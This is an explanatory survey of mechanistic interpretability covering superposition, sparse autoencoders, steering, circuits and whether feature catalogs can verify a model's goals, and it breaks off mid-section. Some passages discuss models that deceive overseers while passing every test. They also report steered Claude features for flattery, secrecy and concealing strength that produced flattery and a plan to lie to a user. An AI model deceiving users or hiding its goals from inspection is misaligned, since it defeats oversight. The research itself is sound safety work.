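# Readable Features and Readable Computation in Large Language Models

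## Features, circuits and two kinds of readability

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of it now concerns large language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. Programmers choose a model's architecture and training objective, but they do not write the rules it follows. An optimization procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every one, but they come with no explanation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the researcher's task to recovering readable source code from the compiled binary of a complicated program.

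Researchers have since learned to extract and name many features, which are patterns inside a model that respond to something a person can describe. They still mostly can't explain how those features combine to produce behavior, and they disagree about how much the names help them judge whether a model is safe.

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. The network then keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result to it, so the list always equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running list the residual stream. The list at one layer for one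 position is an activation. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the positions so far for relevance to the current one and copies information from those that score high. These two jobs are separable. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. A head at the second "Aunt" finds the token that followed the first, "Sally", and copies it forward, which raises the predicted probability of that name.

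The second part, the feedforward block, works on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

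### Why single neurons looked unreadable

The architecture gives some reason to hope that each neuron stands for one thing, because the nonlinear function acts on neurons one at a time. This makes neurons special directions, unlike the entries of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In early vision networks, researchers found some neurons with one clear job, such as detecting curves, but also many "polysemantic" neurons, which responded to unrelated things. The best-known one, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare.

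*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed a reason why individual neurons are hard to interpret. It treats a feature as a direction in a model's activations, so features that are active at the same time add up. A space with n dimensions can hold at most n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that a network uses these slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. Each neuron would then take part in many features and look incoherent on its own.

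To show that this can happen, they trained a very small network to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. When the network had five features to store in two dimensions and all five were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored all five.

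An example shows why rarity matters. Let five arrows of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, one arrow per feature, and let the first feature be active with strength 1. Each arrow's match with the resulting activation is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias b of −0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves the first feature at 0.69 and sets the rest to zero. Now let two features that are not neighbors be active together, each with strength 1. Their arrows partly cancel, so the match is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the feature that lies between them. After the same bias and ReLU, the output shows only that middle feature, which was not active. Such mistakes do little harm if the features seldom occur together.

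Features of language are often very rare. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah notes that a single photograph contains many vertical edges, while his own name might appear once in a hundred million tokens or less often, yet language models still have information about him. This rarity makes superposition plausible in large models, though the toy network does not prove that it happens there. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two other explanations for polysemantic neurons: features might be at right angles to one another without lining up with individual neurons, or noise during training might spread each feature redundantly over several neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had misread the classic examples and that people can now understand most neurons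 directly, including those in language models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes that language models are already "clean" in this way, reporting that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap in this way, one remedy is to leave the model as it is and search for the directions afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. It takes an activation h, encodes it as a much longer list z, and rebuilds the activation from z:

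z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. The whole set of features is called the feature dictionary. Training also pushes most of z to zero, because otherwise the encoder could use thousands of features for every activation, which would not help explain it. One method adds a penalty, so that training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Another imposes a hard limit, where f keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

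Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (1.3, 1.6), and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the rows of W_e are the same three directions, both biases are zero, and f keeps only the largest entry. Then W_e h = (1.3, 1.6, 2.06), so z = (0, 0, 2.06) and the rebuilt activation is (1.236, 1.648), with a squared error of 0.0064. The first two features together could have rebuilt h perfectly, with z = (1.3, 1.6, 0). But under a penalty with λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.29 for that code and about 0.21 for the single-feature code, so training would favor the single feature even though it fits slightly worse.

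The two numbers in h don't determine whether the model computed with the third feature or with the first two. The preference for few active features selected the third, on the assumption that real features are sparse.

The same procedure works at scale. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, includes a dictionary of about 65,000 of them for layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A related network, the transcoder, imitates what a layer computes instead of rebuilding a single activation.

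### Labels, ablation and steering

A sparse autoencoder yields numbered directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages in which the feature is most active, and usually ask another AI model to describe what the passages have in common. For feature 8970 in the Qwen dictionary, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the label "clamping". A label can also describe a feature's effect on the output. Neuronpedia lists one feature, from a dictionary built for an attention layer, as *say "cleaning"* because it raises the scores of "clean", "cleaning" and Chinese words with the same meaning.

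A feature's label is a hypothesis that can be wrong in two ways. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. Sensitivity is harder to measure because someone first has to find the concept in a representative body of text. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets for each of four concepts. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other features did not match their labels perfectly, and the researchers saw some evidence that several features jointly represent a broad topic.

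Even a label that passes both tests is evidence only of a correlation, which can mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a vision network that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and a dog-head detector only in the next. A simple classifier trained on the earlier layer will find a "dog" signal, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict dogs very well, even though the network has not yet formed a dog-head feature.

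Researchers therefore intervene on the model, using ablation or steering. Ablation means switching off a part of the model to see what changes. In the small example above, ablating the third feature subtracts 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and leaves almost nothing, (0.064, −0.048), for later layers. If the model then does much worse on a task, the feature mattered for that task. If nothing changes, the feature may be unused, or another part of the model may have compensated. Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs. Adding three units of the same feature turns h into (3.1, 4.0), and researchers then check whether the output shifts as they would expect from the feature's label. A shift is evidence that the direction can cause the behavior, but weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use, because a large change to h can produce activations that never arise from real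 text.

### Circuits

The word "circuit" entered the field with *Zoom In* (2020), an article by Olah's team at OpenAI about vision networks. A circuit is a set of model parts, and the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. In the talk cited above, Olah shows a car detector whose incoming weights are positive for windows in the upper part of its field and for wheels in the lower part. He compares the descriptions "window", "wheel" and "car" to variable names in a program, and adds that "the weights are the code". Someone who knew only the three names would not know that the wheels have to be at the bottom.

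The Aunt Sally example also rests on a circuit. An attention head in an early layer has to record, at each position, which token came just before it, before a head in a later layer can find the position right after "Aunt". Researchers call the later head an induction head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

### Readable vocabulary, readable computation and opacity

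A model has a *readable vocabulary* when people can find its features and label them correctly. Finding a feature doesn't guarantee that people can label it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the claim that features exist as directions and the claim that people can understand them as independent assumptions, and Bereska and Gavves allow that a model may use features that have no meaning to people. To show that a model has a readable vocabulary, researchers would need a dictionary of features that reconstructs activations accurately enough for the model to work normally on the reconstructions, labels that prove specific and sensitive on fresh text, and interventions whose effects match the labels. They would also need to know that the dictionary is missing little. The 13 million features that Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet in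 2024 included some for neighborhoods of San Francisco, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops there, so Anthropic estimated that at least a hundred times as many features had not been found.

A model has *readable computation* when people can explain how its features or other parts produce one another and the output, well enough to predict new cases. To show this, researchers write down what the circuit does, then correctly predict how the model will behave on inputs they didn't use to form the explanation and what will change if they edit particular weights. Olah reports a demanding version of this test for curve detectors in a vision network, in which researchers used their understanding of the circuit to write all of it from scratch.

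Researchers have come close to a readable account of the computation in very small language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that a transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward block amounts to a set of tables. The tables list how much an earlier token A raises or lowers the chance that token C comes right after the current token B. They had much less success with feedforward blocks, which every full-scale model contains.

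Opacity, in the sense that matters most for AI safety, is the inability to verify what a trained system wants. Here, a system wants an outcome if its computation selects actions because they lead to that outcome, including in situations nobody has tested. Sawant and Krejčí note that training on human feedback can produce desirable behavior on the surface without any guarantee that the model has internalized the values behind it. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts an algorithm that does the assigned task with one that tricks people into thinking it does. The two could look the same on every test that people can check. Verification would have to support the much stronger claim, roughly as Olah phrases it, that the model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in.

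Researchers disagree about how much a readable vocabulary of features helps them verify a model's goals. One camp holds that finding the features was the main hurdle, and that people can work on the remaining problems in parallel. On this view, researchers could exhaustively check a complete and correctly labeled dictionary of features, which would bring them most of the way to verifying the model's goals.

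The opposing view is that a system's goals lie in its circuits, in the way features combine to select one action over another. If so, people who had correctly named every feature would still need to read the computation to verify the system's goals.

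## The case that finding features was the main hurdle

The optimists' argument has four steps. First, nobody can read a circuit while its parts are unreadable. Second, superposition made the parts of language models unreadable. Third, dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, finds readable parts even in large models. Fourth, researchers can work on the remaining problems in parallel. No single author makes the whole argument in this form, but researchers, mostly at Anthropic, have defended each step.

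### Why unreadable parts blocked the rest

A network has too many possible internal states to study one by one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw no way to understand or search these states unless they split into independent parts that people can understand separately. For example, 100 features that can each be on or off allow about 10³⁰ combinations, but a person who knows that the features act independently only has to learn the 100 features to understand every combination.

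Connections are also hard to interpret when neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. If a larger model had a strong weight from such a neuron to another that also responded to four unrelated things, the weight could matter for any of sixteen pairings, and its value would not show which. Olah could read the weights into his car detector only because he knew what the neurons at both ends responded to. The one-layer models that people can read as tables also fit the argument, because the tables relate tokens to other tokens, and people already understand tokens.

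Sources differ in how confidently they blame superposition for neurons with several unrelated meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls such neurons a roadblock and superposition one hypothesized cause. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the cause as settled. He writes that Anthropic's researchers found a few readable neurons in language models, but that the vast majority mixed many words and concepts incoherently, and that superposition blocked progress for a while.

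Bricken and colleagues' experiments favor the cautious version. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and many neurons still had several meanings. Training reduces a model's loss, and a neuron with two meanings can give a lower loss than a neuron with one. Suppose four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each determine a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

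This weakens the claim that superposition explains every unreadable neuron, but it supports the rest of the argument. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build models whose neurons were readable from the start. They concluded that changing the architecture could not fully achieve this in language models, so the remaining option was to look for features after training.

### A one-layer model

In their main experiment, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations. The resulting dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

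Some of its features reflected distinctions that the researchers had not thought to look for. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers then noticed that it responded to base64 text that decodes into ordinary readable characters.

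To find out whether such features were typical, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged how well an explanation fitted examples from across the range of activation strengths, because many neurons look coherent if one reads only the texts that activate them most. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to judge which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, trained a sparse autoencoder on a different one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the resulting features made sense.

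Anthropic made the boldest statement of the optimists' case when it announced the paper, describing the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues illustrated the possible scale of the engineering problem with a layer of 10,000 neurons. A dictionary with 100 features per neuron would have a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, for a total of 20 billion. Training such a dictionary might cost more than training the model itself. Bricken and colleagues also wrote that decomposing a model into parts is "just the beginning" of mechanistic interpretability, and that turning small findings into an understanding of a whole model would remain a fundamental barrier.

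### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic reported that the method worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features |
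|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The researchers compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 neurons and again found the features much easier to explain. In a random sample of features, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer, so the dictionary did not just reproduce individual neurons.

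Many features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers gave Claude the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature was the most active on average in each. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text.

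Another feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set the feature to a high value on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, Claude predicted the result the code would have given without the bug. When they made one small change to the prompt as well, Claude rewrote the faulty code correctly.

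The best-known demonstration also used steering. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic then made "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with this feature amplified. Amodei recalls that it brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

Such results are stronger evidence than a list of well-chosen examples. The researchers labeled the features by reading texts that activated them, then tested the labels by changing the features on texts where they were inactive. The effects on the output matched the labels. But the researchers often set the features to five or ten times the highest value the model produces by itself, so the usual caution about steering with large changes applies.

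Templeton and colleagues also found features that seemed relevant to safety, including ones for backdoors in code, flattery, secrecy, biological weapons, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. Steering also worked on several of these. With the flattery feature at five times its maximum, Claude told a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" that he was an unmatched genius. With the secrecy feature at the same level, Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user.

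The researchers warned readers not to infer much from the existence of these features. A model trained on many stories of betrayal needs a way to represent betrayal. They also distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. When they asked Claude how it felt, one of the active features concerned AI escaping human control. They pointed out that this doesn't imply malicious goals, since the model might use the same feature to explain that it is harmless. They showed that many of the features might be useful for safety, but not that any were.

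The researchers did show that readable features make it easier to start reading a computation. They gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features that mattered most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, although the sentence mentions neither California nor the Lakers. When they asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

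This roughly fits the optimists' expectation that once features are identified, the steps between them begin to make sense. But Templeton and colleagues called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the same method mostly found features of the input or the output and no interesting steps in between.

Dictionaries have since become ordinary research tools. OpenAI trained one for GPT-4 in 2024, and researchers have published others for open models, such as the Qwen dictionary on Neuronpedia. Anthropic moved from studying single features to tracing how features affect one another. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic researchers used the resulting tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model picks a rhyming word in advance and writes toward it. Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in 2026.

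### The next five hurdles

In July 2024, two months after the results on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic published *The Next Five Hurdles*, a note by Olah. He wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important open problem. After that he might have listed scalability, meaning how to get from a large set of understandable parts to an understanding of the whole model. He now saw very significant progress on superposition and identified five further hurdles.

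The first problem was that the dictionaries had captured only some of the features the model represents. One possible reason is cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds up a single feature over several layers. Training improves predictions regardless of where in the network a feature arises, so a dictionary for one layer may capture only a fragment of the feature. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the residual stream partly for this reason, since it contains the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, but that doesn't help with features that later layers complete.

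Attention superposition is the same problem in attention heads. If several heads perform one function together, and each head contributes to many functions, no head will make sense alone. Interference weights are connections that exist only because features overlap, and they make circuits harder to read from the weights. The last hurdle, zooming out, is to turn an enormous number of features and circuits into an account of the model that people can follow. Olah listed actually understanding the network as a final challenge beyond these five.

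Three of these hurdles still concern finding the right parts, and the other two concern what to do with them. Olah, perhaps the most prominent optimist, therefore treated the features found so far as an unfinished first step. His optimism was about the order in which problems could be tackled. Superposition had made it hard even to investigate the problems that depended on it, but he thought the five hurdles did not necessarily block one another. He also thought people could already begin studying how networks work as wholes, and that progress on any of the hurdles would make this easier.

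This claim is easier to defend than the phrase "main hurdle" may suggest, because finding features could have been the bottleneck without being most of the work. The five problems are also not fully independent. Someone who traces a circuit through a dictionary with missing features will find gaps in the circuit, and may not be able to tell whether a step is missing from the model or only from the dictionary.

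The number of features is itself a difficulty, and Olah proposed an answer in 2023. Features often come in families that differ along a few variables. Anthropic's researchers had seen neurons that seemed to stand for a particular token in a particular language. If such a family covered 1,000 tokens and 50 languages, it would have 50,000 members, but a person could describe it in one sentence. Olah hoped that larger models would be organized this way, which would make them easier to understand, just as a database can be easy to understand even with millions of entries.

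Olah also sketched how a complete set of features might help verify a claim such as "a model will never lie". Researchers might be able to cover all of a model's behavior by going through this finite set one feature at a time. He thought this would require solving scalability as well as superposition, and he called the idea vague and highly speculative. He did not propose that naming the features would be enough to determine a model's goals.

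In 2025, Amodei thought interpretability had a realistic path toward a kind of MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, but he feared that very powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

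### How much of the vocabulary is missing

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million seems to include the dead entries in the largest dictionary. If only the 12 million live entries are counted, the share of a billion concepts found drops from about 3% to about 1%.

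Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by checking for features for concepts that Claude knew. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that a dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A dictionary would therefore need roughly a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

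San Francisco's coffee shops are an example of such rare concepts. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features were missing as the 13 million he counted, assuming that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. That would be at least 1.3 billion missing features, which is close to Amodei's figure. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter. He thought they might be the vast majority of features, and that those rarer than a certain level might be impossible to find without a much more efficient method.

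Templeton and colleagues suggested that if a sparse autoencoder has to see each feature a fixed number of times, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, so on that assumption, learning a hundred times as many features would take about ten thousand times as much computation. The researchers expected that finding all the features in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training Claude had taken, and said that this was not tenable.

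One weakness of the coffee-shop argument, which Templeton and colleagues also noted, is that a model can represent a specific thing by combining general features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A model could represent a coffee shop the same way, so the dictionary might be less incomplete than the count suggests. But anyone reading the dictionary entry by entry would find nothing about the shop, and would need to know which features the model combines to represent it.

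Researchers can also measure incompleteness without deciding what counts as a concept. They replace a model's activations with the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared this damage with the damage from switching off the feedforward block. They found that reconstructions from the 4,096-feature dictionary did 21% as much damage, so they said that the dictionary recovered 79% of the block's contribution. A version of the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

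The share of the loss that a dictionary recovers depends on how many features may be active at once. In an April 2024 update, Anthropic reported testing dictionaries of 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Reconstructions with an average of 82 active features per token recovered 95.7% of the loss. Those with 33 recovered 90.4%, and those with 9, which give the shortest and most readable descriptions, recovered only 83.9%.

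Percentages like these can make a dictionary look more faithful than it is, because they compare it with switching off part of the model, which is a drastic change. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a more informative comparison with models trained using less compute. When they passed GPT-4's activations through a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

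The two kinds of measurement can differ so much because a model's loss falls very slowly as the computing power used in training grows. Suppose loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power would then have a loss only 12% higher, although it might be far less capable. A reconstruction that seems nearly perfect can therefore leave out much of what the model learned in the later, more compute-intensive part of training. Dictionary learning works at scale in the sense that it finds millions of readable features in large models, but the evidence doesn't support the further premise that this vocabulary is nearly complete.

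### What a partial vocabulary can do

Amodei replies that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. An incomplete dictionary may also cover more than it seems to. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries, broad features often split into narrower ones, as the base64 feature did, so they suggested that a small dictionary could summarize a larger one.

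Results from Claude 3 Sonnet gave some support to this view. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart nearby in the smallest. Someone using only the smallest dictionary would have missed that subject and had no sign that it was missing.

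Olah also said that rare features matter less because they seldom come up. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of a model's ordinary behavior. It is less reassuring for safety, where people worry about behavior that appears only in unusual situations.

The best argument for a partial vocabulary is that it can reveal things nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't erase text that is still in its context. Among the features active just before Claude answered, the researchers noticed one for internal conflict and dilemmas. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The researchers remarked that they might not have predicted the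 conflict feature's role in advance. Someone training a detector for a single chosen concept would have had to think of internal conflict first.

To find a problem this way, researchers only need the relevant feature to be in the dictionary already, but they can't rule a problem out without some assurance about the features missing from it. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to reliably detect most problems, which is far less demanding than the "never" claims that Olah hoped a complete set of features might one day support.

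## Whether named features are the model's own variables

Even a complete and well-labeled dictionary of features would help little with verification if the model did not compute with those features. When researchers say that a model has a feature for giraffes, they may mean only that its activations contain enough information to tell whether a text is about giraffes. They may also mean that later parts of the model use this information, or that those parts use it as the label suggests, as a variable that stands for giraffes.

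An accurate reconstruction of the model's activations, or a classifier that picks out texts about giraffes, shows only that the information is present in the model, as with the "dog" signal in Olah's hypothetical vision network. Ablation can show that the model uses a direction. Showing that the model uses it as labeled is harder, because an intervention can have the expected effect even when the label names the wrong variable.

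### A model that draws animals

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrated the problem in an online discussion with an imaginary model that draws whatever animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers summarize the request in fifty numbers, such as the animal's furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone. They contain no variable for "giraffe", only geometric procedures that turn the numbers into shapes.

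Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the drawing half, using requests for far more than fifty kinds of animal. Bushnaq guessed that it would find features for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and that a larger dictionary would add narrower ones, such as "fat giraffe".

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the fifty numbers lie along perpendicular directions and a giraffe sets each of them to 1. A dictionary with one feature per number rebuilds this activation perfectly, using fifty active features whose strengths add up to 50. A dictionary with a feature that points along the giraffe's whole activation also rebuilds it perfectly, but it uses one active feature of strength √50, or about 7.1, so the penalty is about a seventh as large. As long as the dictionary has room for every animal, training favors features for animals over features for the numbers the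 model uses.

Ablation and steering would seem to confirm the labels. Removing the giraffe feature would erase all fifty numbers and ruin the drawing. Adding it to an empty activation would set all fifty correctly and produce a giraffe. To expose the mistake, researchers would have to test something outside the list of animals, such as Bushnaq's example of a unicorn. If someone sets the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model draws one, even if its training data contained no unicorns and its first thirty layers could never have produced those numbers. This result follows from an account based on the fifty numbers but not from a list of known animals.

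Bushnaq argued more generally that the most useful variables for an algorithm are those that combine freely, as temperature and volume do in physics. Such variables are often all active at once, so a method that looks for rarely active features will tend to miss them.

Another participant replied that language models differ from the drawing model, which does the same task on every input. A language model can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. If it kept separate variables for every task, it would need far more numbers than an activation has, and most would be wasted on combinations that never occur, such as a particular animal height together with a particular mood of a Latin verb. So it reuses the same directions for different tasks. The variables for any one task may all be active together, but they are still rarely active overall because the task is rare.

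On this view, a limited dictionary is an advantage. An autoencoder that has to cover thousands of tasks has too few features to use a thousand on individual animals, so it may instead learn fifty that are active together. This is a good reason to expect sparse autoencoders to work better on language models than on the drawing model. But the constraint weakens as dictionaries grow. A dictionary with a billion features might have room for a separate feature for each animal, and researchers build larger dictionaries because smaller ones miss so much.

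### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, then on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a wider argument in his 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He thought there was good evidence that networks represent many things as directions. But he doubted that they represent everything they compute with as directions, or that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalog of features would completely describe the model.

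Some variables may have no meaning outside the computation they belong to. For example, many programs keep a counter of how many times they have repeated a step. The counter's job is simple, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, someone who collected the texts on which it was high would struggle to label it without first understanding the computation.

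A model may also be able to do something without having a feature for it. Smith took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose a move because it came out best in a long search through possible continuations. The program's state then contains the decision, but perhaps no representation of the reasons. Smith used this as a clear case of knowledge that nobody could read from a single internal variable, though he would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model. If language models also have tacit knowledge, the estimates of how many features are missing from Claude's dictionaries may be too high, because they assume that the model has a feature for every coffee shop it can recall.

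Adding features to a dictionary can make it match the model's own variables less closely. Suppose a model uses six features to represent three colors and three shapes. A large dictionary may instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for every example in its training data.

Smith worked on sparse autoencoders and thought the research had some use, since features can be enough to find examples of worrying behavior. He objected to the idea that people could guarantee a model's safety by cataloging and checking its features, because that assumes the model has a readable feature for everything that matters.

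Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai extended the criticism to a family of methods in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), published by the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They distinguished features of the activations, which help describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They argued that studying the activations of each layer in isolation will probably yield features of the activations.

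In Smith's example, the six features and the nine combinations can each rebuild the same activations. To find out which set the model uses, researchers have to look at what later layers do with those activations. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a co-author agreed that it contains no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may".

### Features of random networks

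One way to test Bushnaq's concern is to train sparse autoencoders on the activations of a network with random weights. These activations contain information about the text, but no later layer has learned to use it. If sparse autoencoders mostly pick up patterns in the text, they should find readable features in this network too.

A participant in the discussion of the drawing model had already tried this with colleagues on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on its feedforward blocks, then did the same after randomizing the model's weights. The random network's features looked much worse. Most were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a particular token. When the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomized everything else, the most interesting ones responded to a few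 related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

The difference is less clear in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each token's embedding replaced by a new random vector every time the token occurred. For 100 features from each autoencoder, an AI model wrote a label and then used it to predict which tokens in other texts would activate the feature. The scores for random and trained networks were often similar, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits the early result.

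Heap and colleagues did find a difference that these scores missed. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so a label such as "the word *salt*" can predict a feature's activity very well. A high score therefore shows that the label fits, but not that the network had to learn anything to produce the feature.

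*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) began by testing autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 entries, and about 20 features were active at a time. Each autoencoder had the right dictionary size and level of sparsity.

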